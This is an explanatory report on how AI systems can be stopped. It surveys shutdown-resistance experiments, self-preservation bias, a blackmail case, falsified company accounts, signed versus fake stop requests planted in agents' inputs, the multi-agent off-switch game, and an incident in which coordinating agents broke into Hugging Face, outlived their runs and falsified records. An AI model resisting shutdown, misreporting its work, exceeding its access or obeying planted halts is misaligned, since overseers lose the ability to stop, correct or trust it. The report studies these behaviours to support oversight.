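| Original instructions, with the shutdown after the task instead of during it | 100% |

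OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time under the last three conditions, in 500 runs each. No failures in 1,000 runs is strong evidence that failures are rare, but the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent, because at that rate there would be roughly a 5 per cent chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 runs ($(1 - 0.003)^{1000} \approx 0.05$). Rajamanoharan and Nanda accept that resistance might reappear in a larger sample or a modified test.

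The threat of a wipe did not bring the resistance back, and the models did not resist after finishing the maths. Both should have happened if the models valued survival for its own sake. When Gemini failed to comply despite the advance warning, it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to finish its task, or at least not lose its work. Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that ambiguous instructions caused the resistance, and that it points to a risk of accidents more than to models with an agenda of their own.

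However, the theoretical case for resistance does not depend on a survival instinct, and an agent whose only goal is to finish its task has no reason to resist shutdown once the task is done. One reader of the Google DeepMind post objected similarly that the models may well have recognised that avoiding shutdown would help with the task, but given more weight to explicit instructions. One of the researchers replied that the results fit this narrow, task-specific reasoning, but are not evidence that training has given models a general tendency to keep themselves running.

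Both expect trouble when a task conflicts with a shutdown and nobody has said which comes first. The finance manager can specify this in her agent's instructions, but she may not find the right words. In their own version of the test, Rajamanoharan and Nanda found that Palisade's clearest instructions worked less well than the ones they had written themselves.

### Interrupting ordinary work

A model may also have good reason to doubt a message telling it to stop. Agents read emails, web pages and files from strangers, who can plant instructions in them, an attack called prompt injection. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) therefore gave models a way to check who had sent a request to stop. They took recordings of AI agents at work, cut each one off partway, inserted the request, and observed what a model did next.

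Every shutdown request carried a digital signature. An operator creates a signature with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the operator signed exactly that message. The signature covered the wording of the request, the task and the time, so an attacker could not copy it onto a different message. The instructions in each test identified the trusted operator's key. The model could stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it, or ask the test software to check the signature and then decide.

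The researchers used 50 tasks from each of three collections. In SWE-bench Verified, agents fix bugs in real software. In Terminal-Bench 2, they do various jobs by typing commands. SWE-chat contains recordings of developers working with coding agents. The six requests ranged from a plain "stop now" to an emergency halt, a scheduled shutdown and a warning that the agent had nearly used up its budget. With ten interruption points for each request, seven models faced 7 × 150 × 6 × 10 = 63,000 tests. They failed to comply in the following percentages:

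| Model | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3 | 3.9 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Fable 5 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| All models | 0.8 | 3.6 | 1.4 |

These percentages exclude replies in which the model neither stopped nor kept working, such as empty or garbled ones. On Terminal-Bench, such replies made up another 6.0 per cent, so the models clearly stopped in only 90.3 per cent of tests. Qwen stopped in 73.9 per cent and DeepSeek in 71.5 per cent. An operator who got no clear answer would have to end the program some other way.

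Some models carried on even after the software had confirmed the signature. On SWE-chat, 60.8 per cent of the failures came after a confirmed signature, compared with 25.1 per cent on SWE-bench and 11.4 per cent on Terminal-Bench. These are shares of the failures, and the failure rate after confirmation was much lower. On SWE-chat, models failed in 1.37 per cent of all tests and got a confirmed signature in 73.6 per cent, so the rate was

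$$\frac{1.37\% \times 0.608}{0.736} \approx 1.1\%$$

The same calculation gives about 0.3 per cent for SWE-bench and 0.9 per cent for Terminal-Bench. Qwen did worst, failing in 5.4 per cent of the SWE-chat tests in which it had a confirmed signature. On Terminal-Bench it failed in 1.8 per cent of tests with a confirmed signature and 28.7 per cent of the others. The models chose whether to check, and a model inclined to obey may also be more likely to check, so this does not prove that checking makes a model comply.

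Biyani and colleagues used another AI model to sort the failures by the reason the tested model gave. The table shows the percentage of failures with each reason:

| Stated reason | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request seems suspicious | 7.8 | 38.6 | 20.7 |
| The task comes first | 12.0 | 22.0 | 25.8 |
| The work is nearly finished | 14.4 | 5.4 | 8.0 |
| Agrees to stop, but picks "postpone" | 1.8 | 0.0 | 18.5 |
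| Treats the request as a deadline | 4.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| No reason given | 52.1 | 23.9 | 9.1 |
| Other | 7.8 | 9.3 | 17.1 |

The reasons models give may not be the real causes, but they suggest different remedies. A model that agrees to stop but picks the wrong command has mainly misunderstood the procedure. A model that finds the request suspicious could check the signature, though few that did so on Terminal-Bench checked it. A model that puts the task first is closer to what the theory predicts. In one test, Kimi responded to the budget warning with, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget."

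The model used the commands for postponing or refusing in only 17 per cent of failures on SWE-bench and 29 per cent on Terminal-Bench. In most of the others, it issued the next command for its task. A monitor that checked only for refusals would miss these failures.

Failure rates also depended on when the request came. On SWE-bench, DeepSeek's rate rose from 1.6 per cent near the start of a recording to 6.1 per cent near the end, and the models as a group more often claimed to be nearly finished. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen's rate fell from 21.6 to 2.9 per cent, mostly because it called fewer requests suspicious. A developer who tested only one model at one point in one kind of task could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

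Models might behave better if they recognise that they are being tested. In Google DeepMind's experiment, Gemini's output raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle in a third of its failures under the original instructions. Biyani and colleagues asked two other AI models to estimate the probability that each recording came from a test. Their estimates averaged 0.95 for SWE-bench, 0.98 for Terminal-Bench and 0.79 for SWE-chat, compared with 0.81 for recordings of real use. The SWE-chat results are therefore less open to this doubt, although these estimates do not show whether the tested model recognised the test.

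The goals in these tests all came from the task the model was given. A model that had acquired a harmful goal in training might resist more. Biyani and colleagues suggest repeating the tests on models deliberately trained to have such goals.

### Requests from an unknown sender

Before adding signatures, Biyani and colleagues sent the same six requests as plain text that the models could not verify. The reported failure rates on Terminal-Bench were much higher without signatures, at 47.5 per cent for Qwen, compared with 11.7 per cent with them, and 23.0 per cent for Fable 5, compared with zero. Part of the difference comes from scoring, because the unsigned tests counted every reply without a clear decision to stop as a failure. The first two columns below apply that stricter rule to both sets of tests.

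The researchers also planted 32 fake emergency halts for each model in files and database results that the agents read during their tasks. The right response to these was to keep working. The last column shows how many of the fake halts stopped each model.

| Model on Terminal-Bench | Did not stop, signature check available | Did not stop, no check | Stopped by a fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 26.1% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
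| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 5.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 6.1% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.6% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.2% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |

Six of the seven models stopped more reliably when they could check the signature. DeepSeek did worse, largely because a fifth of its replies contained no clear decision. The longer procedure may have given it more chances to make mistakes.

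Without a signature check, most of the models that best obeyed genuine requests to stop were also the most likely to obey fake ones. Gemini stopped for 96 per cent of the genuine requests, but also for 26 of the 32 fakes. Qwen ignored every fake, but also nearly half of the genuine requests. DeepSeek best balanced obeying genuine requests and ignoring fakes, although 32 fakes are too few to measure small differences between models.

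Training a model to obey every "stop" message would therefore create a new weakness. Someone with a grudge against the furniture maker could hide an emergency halt in an invoice and prevent two hundred suppliers from getting paid. Emergency stops on ordinary machines have a similar problem. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) points out that anyone can press the red button beside an escalator, and that pressing it without cause can injure riders.

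A signature reduces this problem because the finance manager can produce a valid one and the person with the grudge cannot. She then has to keep her key secret but within reach in an emergency. If she uses a button that ends the program from outside, the agent does not have to accept her instruction as genuine. She still needs the agent to carry out her instruction if she wants it to stop in an orderly way, for instance by listing the payments still in progress.

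Models from the same developer can respond very differently to an unsigned request to stop. Biyani and colleagues gave 19 models a plain "stop now" during 50 SWE-bench tasks. Fifteen failed to comply at most 10 per cent of the time. Anthropic's Opus 5 never failed, but its Sonnet 5 failed 44 per cent of the time. The small Qwen 3.5 9B failed 78 per cent of the time.

### Leaving the decision to the model

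People may give an agent a problem to solve, rather than a direct order, when the right solution is to shut itself down, give up some of its access or hand its work to a replacement. *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models in 142 such scenarios, each with a simulated person and simulated tools. In one scenario, a research assistant learns that stopping for a security update will mean its permanent deletion, and the administrator lets it choose whether to stop. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite said it would keep running, and it never used the shutdown tool.

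Zhang and colleagues found self-preservation in 26.4 per cent of the conversations. In 70 per cent of those cases, or about 18 per cent of all conversations, the person did not get the outcome they needed. The rate ranged from 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon to 64 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had complied with nearly every signed request in the *ShutdownMod* tests. A model that obeys direct orders may therefore still fail to stop when it has to decide for itself.

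Zhang and colleagues' 26.4 per cent includes behaviour much milder than sabotage, such as arguing, delaying, and handing the decision back to the human. A finance manager might be glad if her agent asked her to decide, and in the off-switch game the agent should do that. But 43 per cent of the cases are harder to excuse, because the model appeared to comply in the conversation while the record of its tool use showed that it never took the step it had promised or claimed to have taken.

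Self-preservation also blocked the outcome less often when the agent faced restriction instead of deletion, in 12 per cent of conversations compared with 24 per cent. Google DeepMind, by contrast, found that the threat of a wipe made no difference. The most likely explanation is that the models it tested had a clear instruction to comply, so they had no decision to make.

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini et al., 2026) tests for a subtler problem. The researchers asked 23 models whether a company should replace one AI system with another that had slightly better test scores. Each model considered the same figures twice, once as the system in use and once as the proposed replacement. An unbiased model should make the same recommendation in both roles. The researchers counted how often a model recommended keeping the old system when it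 was in that role, but replacing it when it was in the role of the new one.

Thirteen of the 23 models did this in more than 40 per cent of the 1,000 scenarios. The rate was 3.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 61.3 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 77.7 per cent for a fast version of Grok 4. The models often brought up switching costs that nobody had mentioned when they played the old system, but they dismissed the same costs when they played the new one. Explicitly telling one Qwen model to accept replacement lowered its rate from 76.6 to 32.1 per cent.

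A model might be arguing for whichever side it is assigned, so Migliarini and colleagues also asked the models to judge as outsiders. The models' recommendations as the new system mostly matched their outside judgment, but the most biased models' recommendations as the old system did not, so the distortion came mainly from resisting replacement. A low score does not prove good judgment either, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 often agreed to make way for systems with worse test results. The finance manager would do better to get her comparison of payment systems from someone other than the payments agent.

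Asking a model what it thinks of being switched off is a poor substitute for these tests. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested 24 models on 904 scenarios, one of which asks the model whether it would like people to remove an off switch that can terminate it instantly. Models did best in the corrigibility category, averaging 4.24 out of 5. But self-preservation scores were almost unrelated to how well a model behaved otherwise, so good conduct in general is not much of a guide to self-preservation.

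A model may also be told to shut down a different AI system. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Yujin Potter and colleagues, 2026), which Zhang and colleagues cite, reports that agents protected other agents they had been instructed to shut down. This matters to anyone who plans to use one AI system as the off switch for another.

### Heading off the request

Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that an agent would get a perfect score in the *ShutdownMod* tests if it manipulated its operator into never asking it to stop. In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave Claude models access to fictional company emails. According to Thorstad, a model learned from the emails that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

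Whether Claude Opus 4 believed it was being tested seems to have made a large difference to its behaviour. According to Zhang and colleagues, it resorted to blackmail in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it said it was a test. These beliefs were not assigned at random, so they may not explain the whole gap. Still, the result is a reason to worry that obviously artificial tests make models look safer than they are.

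An agent can also delay its own shutdown by hiding bad news. In *Survive at All Costs*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) put four models in charge of a company's annual accounts and told them that repeated losses would get them dismissed. All four reported accurately in the two profitable years. In the third year of losses, they reported a false profit in 40 to 80 per cent of runs, and often altered the underlying records too. When the researchers asked about the alterations and showed them evidence, three of the four denied making any. Each model did the job only five times, so the percentages are rough.

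Lu and colleagues also gave 20 models 1,000 written dilemmas and asked each for both a public answer and a hidden "inner thought". GPT-5-Chat chose to protect itself, even though this would harm society, in 0.9 per cent of its public answers and 92.7 per cent of its hidden ones. The hidden answers are weaker evidence than the false accounts, because a model that has to invent a secret thought may write whichever makes the better story.

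Thorstad objects to using the maths experiment as evidence of catastrophic risk because continuing to solve the problems would not have caused significant harm. The false accounts would have been harmful in a real company, but nobody in that experiment told the agent to stop. In the *ShutdownMod* tests, the orders were clear and signed, but the agents were doing routine software work. No agent in these experiments received a verified order to stop while its task was causing serious harm. If models treat such an order as a warning, as Thorstad expects, they may obey it more readily than an order to abandon a bug fix.

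## Systems used through intermediaries

The finance manager's button works best if she notices the trouble herself and her agent does all its work in one program. Many companies have a more complicated setup that involves intermediaries. Some are between the principal and the AI system, such as the firm that sells the software or the one that owns the computers it runs on. Others are between the system and its effects, such as a sub-agent, another company's AI system or a person who follows the system's advice. In either case, pressing the button may not stop everything that needs to stop.

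### Companies between the principal and the system

Suppose the furniture maker did not build its payments agent but rents it from an accounting-software firm. The software firm builds the agent on a model from an AI developer and runs it on a cloud company's computers. Each of them can stop something different and sees something different:

| Company | What it can stop | What it is likely to see |
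|---|---|---|
| Furniture maker | The agent's access to its bank account | Its own payments and suppliers' complaints |
| Software firm | The agent, for one customer or for all | Error reports and the agent's commands |
| Cloud company | The computers the agent runs on | How much computing the software firm uses |
| Model developer | The software firm's use of the model | Text sent to the model, if the contract allows it to look |

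If a thief sends forged bank details to three hundred of the software firm's customers, each finance manager sees at most one odd payment. The model developer could halt all three hundred agents at once, but it may not know that anything is wrong, and halting them would also cut off every customer the thief had not targeted.

The US military's use of Claude, a model made by Anthropic, shows how widely knowledge and control of an AI system can be separated. In the war with Iran that began in February 2026, US Central Command used the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026), Claude is among the AI tools the platform uses to propose targets, rank them by strategic importance and help pair weapons with them. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes the data company Palantir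 as the platform's prime software integrator, the firm that joins the data feeds and tools into one product. Anthropic therefore supplies one component of a product that Palantir assembles and the military uses.

On 28 February, the first day of the campaign, a missile hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed at least 120 children. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played, because "we don't know exactly how these models were used". He also said the use had not violated Anthropic's policies, since a human makes the final decision. The Next Web finds these statements hard to reconcile. Amodei may have meant that the military's procedure requires a human decision, but that alone does not establish what happened in this strike.

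Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and several news organisations investigated the strike and concluded that the missile was probably a US-made Tomahawk. MyJoyOnline reports that Pentagon officials have faced questions about whether tools such as Maven identified the target. In June the Pentagon was still investigating and had not publicly accepted responsibility, and The Next Web said Claude's role in the strike, if any, was unknown.

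Anthropic could not have stopped Claude even if it had known more. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company told a US appeals court in April that it has no visibility into its models and no "kill switch" once the Pentagon has deployed them. Newsday (2026) describes the same filing as an answer to the government's claim that Anthropic was a supply-chain security risk, which the Pentagon made after Anthropic refused to let it use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. According to S&P Global, the government argued that Anthropic might manipulate future software updates to interfere with military operations. It did not dispute that the company cannot alter Claude's functions or access on government systems.

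Anthropic offered its lack of an off switch as a reason to trust it. This makes sense for the customer, since an army would not want a supplier to be able to disable its software during a battle. But some customers will therefore see a developer's off switch as a defect, even if it reassures everyone else.

An off switch at Anthropic would have been of little use while the company could not see what Claude was doing. The Pentagon is much better placed to see the results and can presumably remove Claude from its own networks, but the speed of the strikes makes it difficult to use that power in time. Central Command struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Many people may have reviewed targets in parallel, but Elke Schwarz of Queen Mary University of London, quoted by MyJoyOnline, thinks this emphasis on speed and scale leaves very little time to check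 that targets do not include civilians. Switching Claude off after a strike could affect only later strikes.

### Agents that defer alone but not together

An AI system can also act through other AI systems. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) shows that a company can fail to keep a group of agents under control even if each agent defers to people.

They extend the off-switch game, in which an agent unsure of a human's preferences can act, wait for her decision or switch itself off. In the new version, one human oversees several agents, who make this choice at the same time and without communicating. Everyone receives the same payoff, but the agents may disagree about what it will be, and each knows what the others believe. The human knows the true payoffs and usually picks the best option open to her, but she sometimes makes a mistake, especially when the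 options have similar payoffs.

Agrawal and colleagues call an agent individually corrigible if, when all the other agents are off, waiting is at least as good for it as acting or switching off. Their definition for a group uses Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no agent could do better by changing only its own. A group is corrigible if every agent waiting is an equilibrium, and if there is no equilibrium in which some agent does better by acting or switching off than it would by waiting. They leave out equilibria in which agents choose at random.

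In their example, a firm has two agents, each in charge of one advertising campaign, and a marketing manager with an off switch for both. If both campaigns run, the first gets 40 per cent of the budget and the second gets 60 per cent. The joint payoff is therefore $0.4u_1 + 0.6u_2$, where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are what each campaign would be worth alone. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other to lose 0.48, with a standard deviation of 1 in each case. The table gives the payoff that each agent expects, with the first agent's figure first:

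| | Second agent launches | Second agent waits | Second agent scraps its campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| First agent waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| First agent scraps its campaign | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If the other agent has scrapped its campaign, each agent prefers to wait, because waiting is worth 0.49 and launching is worth 0.48. But if both agents are waiting, the first can raise its expected payoff from 0.39 to 0.41 by launching, because the manager then cannot choose to run only the second campaign, which the first agent expects to lose money. Once the first agent launches, the second also does better by launching, with an expected payoff of 0.10 instead of 0.03. The only equilibrium is for both agents to bypass the manager, although each expects to do worse than if both had waited.

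The manager's mistakes make this possible. If she always picked the best option, waiting could never do worse, as in the game with one agent.

Agrawal and colleagues prove that a group of any size is corrigible if and only if each agent in it is, provided that actions taken together are worth exactly the sum of what they are worth separately. Each agent can then ignore the others' contributions when choosing, because those contributions are the same whatever it does. The condition holds when two agents pay unrelated bills from an account that can cover both, but not when there is only enough money for one bill.

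When payoffs don't simply add up, an agent has to consider how much its own action would add to what the other agent is doing. If the second agent acts, the first agent's action adds

$$z = f(u_1, u_2) - u_2$$

where $f$ is the joint payoff. If the agent's beliefs follow a bell curve, it is willing to wait only if

$$|\mu_z| \le \frac{\sigma_z^2}{2\beta}$$

where $\mu_z$ and $\sigma_z^2$ are the mean and variance of $z$, and $\beta$ measures how error-prone the human is. With a variance and $\beta$ of 1, an agent on its own waits if it expects its action to be worth between −0.5 and 0.5.

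Suppose the furniture maker has one agent that orders timber and another that orders hinges. The timber agent expects its order to be worth 0.4, so on its own it waits for approval. But if both orders go ahead, they can share a lorry, which saves 0.15. If the hinge agent orders without asking, the timber order becomes worth 0.55, so the timber agent also orders without asking.

The same formula implies that both agents launching is an equilibrium, though not always the only one, whenever each expects its own campaign to gain more than 0.3 and the other campaign to lose as much. The advertising example therefore doesn't depend on 0.48 being so close to the limit of 0.5. Agrawal and colleagues also report such failures with many other ways of combining payoffs, and call them the norm.

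Real agents can often communicate or act in turn, which might help them agree to wait, but Agrawal and colleagues warn that it could also let them mislead one another. A company that runs several agents together therefore can't rely on testing each one separately. The *ShutdownMod* tests, for example, measured how single agents respond to an order to stop, and the results may not predict how a group will behave.

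### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security weaknesses and had turned off some safeguards to do so. It had intended the agents to work in isolation from one another and from the internet.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what the agents did instead. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and written reasoning. Some of the test tasks were unintentionally impossible, and agents given those tasks started looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents used an improvised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files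 in under a week. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to try to learn how the automatic scorer worked.

Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent quickly joined in. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. METR found from their written reasoning that they thought the group's research into cheating would be useful and were generally inclined to help their peers. These reasons are simpler than the one in the multi-agent off-switch game, where agents bypass the human because of what she might choose if they waited.

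The agents also passed work to one another. One coordinating agent, when active, sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board, and the agents that accepted them often handed parts to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that originated with this coordinator.

By the morning of 12 July, all the central coordinators METR identified in the attack had stopped running, for reasons METR could not determine. Activity dropped sharply, but other agents were still getting into Hugging Face's systems on 13 July. Switching off the coordinators would therefore probably not have ended the attack. Some agents had also set up automatic processes to send information to the board after their own runs ended.

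Hugging Face stopped the intrusion on 13 July by cutting off the agents' access, two days after they first compromised its systems. Its monitoring system, which uses AI to sort real warnings from false ones, had detected the break-in. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company said it had removed the attacker but did not know which model was responsible.

OpenAI could have stopped the agents at their source, but did not know they were attacking anyone. OpenAI's August technical report describes several earlier warnings. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity, which staff linked to the same kind of test. The staff on call advised there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service, so staff took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and resumed the tests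 two days later.

On 17 July, after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, OpenAI contacted it as an ordinary customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. Two days later, an alert flagged suspicious activity inside OpenAI, but nothing at first linked this to Hugging Face. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and said that its investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server.

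By then, nine days had passed since the compromise began, seven since Hugging Face cut off access and four since it announced the incident. The source had been unknown throughout that time. Hugging Face could protect its own systems but could not shut down the agents, while OpenAI could shut them down but did not know it needed to. Nobody ordered the agents to stop, so it made no difference whether they would have obeyed.

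After OpenAI identified the source, it still had to shut down everything connected with it. On 20 July, it halted the tests, disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used to exchange messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that they had created. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down everything that used the family of experimental models involved. They then found one more version, which they shut down on 29 July. OpenAI has since strengthened its emergency procedure, but the case shows that a full stop can take nine days even on a company's own computers.

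The agents' work also remained useful to others after their runs ended. On 19 July, agents based on a different model found material that earlier agents had left in storage and used it to regain administrator access to the internal service. Shutting down the earlier agents would not have prevented this unless someone had also removed that material.

### People who follow a system's advice

People can be intermediaries too. If the payments agent convinces the finance manager that a supplier is dishonest, she may cancel the supplier's contract herself. Switching off the agent will neither restore the contract nor change her mind.

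The Maven platform also acts through people. It proposes targets, and according to Amodei, a human makes the final decision. This ought to give the military a second chance to prevent harm, because that person can reject a bad target even if the system keeps running.

The protection this gives depends on how carefully people check what the system proposes. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, warned in The Next Web that targeting could become so fast that human approval would be hardly more than a "rubber stamp". Jack Shanahan, the retired general who created Project Maven, warned that building Claude into the platform could weaken the role of human judgement. Schwarz adds that people who leave much of their critical thinking to software come to depend on it.

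These warnings do not measure how often people approve bad advice. But the same dependence would weaken an off switch, because someone who no longer questions a system is unlikely to see a reason to stop it. The system's advice also remains after it is switched off, so an officer who already has a list of targets can still use it.

People have an advantage over sub-agents as intermediaries because a warning may be enough to make them reconsider. If the finance manager learns that the agent's case against the supplier rested on a forged letter, she can offer to reinstate the contract. But whoever warns her has to know that she acted on the agent's advice, and a record of the agent's own commands may not show this.

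### Tracing the source and passing on the stop

When somebody discovers a harm, people have to trace it to the system that caused it, then send a stop order to everything that system started. Tracing is easier if every action leaves a record of which agent took it, on whose instructions and for which principal. A timber supplier that receives a strange demand from the furniture maker's sub-agent needs to know at least which company is responsible and whom to call.

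The Hugging Face incident shows how such records can fall short. According to a statement by OpenAI (2026), the agents had used four accounts on four other companies' services, so the evidence was scattered. Hugging Face first tried to analyse its own evidence with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the attack data because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then used an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. OpenAI and Hugging Face eventually identified the source by comparing their findings.

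Records are also unreliable if agents can alter them. METR found clear evidence in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts that agents had falsified part of the record of their actions. The cases were small tests, and the agents' written reasoning showed that they were trying to fool the automatic scorer, not human investigators. But the same technique could mislead an investigator, so companies need to keep an agent's records where that agent cannot change them.

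Once people have found the source, they need to send the order to someone who can carry it out. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Perez recounts that the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. A model developer might have a similar problem if it were asked to stop the furniture maker's agent but could not distinguish that agent from those of the software firm's other customers.

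The order must then reach every sub-agent. Suppose 1,200 agents receive it and each has a 99.9 per cent chance of obeying, independently of the others. The chance that all of them stop is only

$$0.999^{1200} \approx 0.30$$

and on average 1.2 agents keep running. Ending their programs from outside avoids relying on their obedience, but this requires a complete list of what is running and where. The furniture maker could ask its agent to keep such a list, preferably in a place where the agent can add entries but not delete them. It could also use permissions that travel with each delegated task, so that revoking the agent's authority revokes that of its sub-agents too.

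These measures do not cover systems that belong to someone else. If the payments agent has told a supplier's AI system to begin a rush order, the finance manager can ask the supplier to stop it but has no authority over that system. Perez argues that the law should fill such gaps. He proposes a duty to keep an agentic system stoppable at each site where somebody could halt it, and emergency powers to order a stop through infrastructure, such as the computers the system runs on. He would also give supervising authorities and independent evaluators enforceable access to the evidence needed to decide whether to stop a system.

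Perez surveyed 40 instruments for governing AI in the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. None of them fully specified how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when a system may resume. He also had two language models classify about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm. In cases involving agentic systems where a stop was possible but did not happen, people mostly lacked the technical capacity to stop the system, rather than the legal authority. For such systems, a law that gave someone the authority to order a stop would therefore achieve little unless companies also built the means to carry it out.

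Everyone who receives a stop order should also report what they have stopped, what they could not stop and what is left over, such as passwords that still work or unsent messages. The finance manager doesn't know whether her button has stopped Friday's payments until the bank tells her it has cancelled them.

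## When the switch is out of reach, too costly to use, or in other hands

A stop order does nothing if it reaches nobody who can carry it out, and it can backfire if stopping does more damage than the AI system would have done. The furniture maker is unlikely to face either problem, because its payments agent runs in one place and the finance manager could pay two hundred suppliers by hand for a while. A system is harder to stop when people can copy it, when it runs on many machines, or when too many people depend on it.

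### Copies that nobody can recall

A company that runs a model on its own servers can cut off everyone who uses it. The developer of an open-weight model gives up that power on release. It can delete the model from its website, but anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep running them, even offline. No one can shut down every copy, because each person controls only their own.

This makes a model harder to recall than a car. A carmaker that gets back 99 per cent of 10,000 cars with bad brakes has removed about 99 per cent of the danger. But if 10,000 people have downloaded a dangerous model and 99 per cent of them delete it, 100 copies remain, and any one of them can be used to make 10,000 more.

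Deletion is also hard to check. Perez points out that people can copy a model's parameters quickly, and that further training can make a descendant hard to recognise. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Everalbum, a photo app company, to delete the face-recognition models it had built from its users' pictures. The commission had to rely on the company's sworn statement that it had deleted them. With an open-weight model, the authorities wouldn't have a complete list of people to ask for such a statement.

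Training a model to accept shutdown does not solve this, because people with the parameters can retrain it. Cullen and colleagues retrained Llama models, whose parameters Meta publishes, to care less about when they shut down. Somebody else could use the same files to train the opposite behaviour. California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut down a model and its derivatives, but only those under the developer's control.

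On the other hand, open-weight copies protect their users from other people's off switches. A company that runs its own copy can keep working when a supplier withdraws a model, whether or not the supplier had a good reason.

### Finding every machine

A system can also be out of reach because it is running in too many places, some of them unknown. Michael Vermeer of RAND told Hall that defenders could isolate or contain a system with existing security tools as long as they knew where it was running. He has also explored a much more speculative response for worst cases, in which "hunter/killer" AI agents would track down and disrupt a rogue system.

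If the system can start new copies of itself, defenders have to find copies faster than it makes them. Suppose that each hour they stop a share $s$ of the running copies, and that each surviving copy starts $r$ new ones on average. The number of copies then changes each hour by a factor of

$$(1-s)(1+r)$$

The number of copies shrinks only if $s$, the share that defenders stop each hour, is greater than $r/(1+r)$, where $r$ is the number of new copies each survivor starts per hour. If each survivor starts a new copy every two hours, then $r = 0.5$ and defenders must stop more than a third of the copies every hour. If they stop 40 per cent an hour, 1,000 copies fall to about 80 in a day, but if they stop only 30 per cent, the 1,000 grow to more than 3,000. These rates are invented, but they show that the number of copies can keep growing even when defenders stop hundreds an hour.

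### From one credential to a data centre

People can intervene at many points between an agent's password and the power station. Feldgoise and colleagues observe that each level has its own "intervention owners", who have the technical control to carry out a stop. They also note that each level offers narrow and broad options. For example, someone who controls a network can block one address temporarily or disconnect many. The table combines their examples with a similar list in Perez.

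| Where people intervene | Who usually controls it | What else stops | What may carry on |
|---|---|---|---|
| One credential, such as a bank login | The company using the agent | Other programs that share the login | The agent, which may try another route |
| One network address | Whoever runs the network | Other traffic from that address | The agent, if it can connect from elsewhere |
| The server running the agent's program | The company using the agent, or its cloud provider | The agent's unfinished tasks | Commands already sent, or a new copy on another server |
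| The servers running the model | The model provider | Other customers' use of the model | The agent's program and its earlier commands |
| One chip | The data centre's operator | Other work on that chip | The same model on other chips |
| A data centre's power | The operator or the electricity company | Everything in the building | Copies in other buildings |

The right level depends on the incident. Feldgoise and colleagues suggest that blocking an address or cutting off an account could be enough if a criminal is using a commercial model. An agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require several broader measures at once, and more people to coordinate them.

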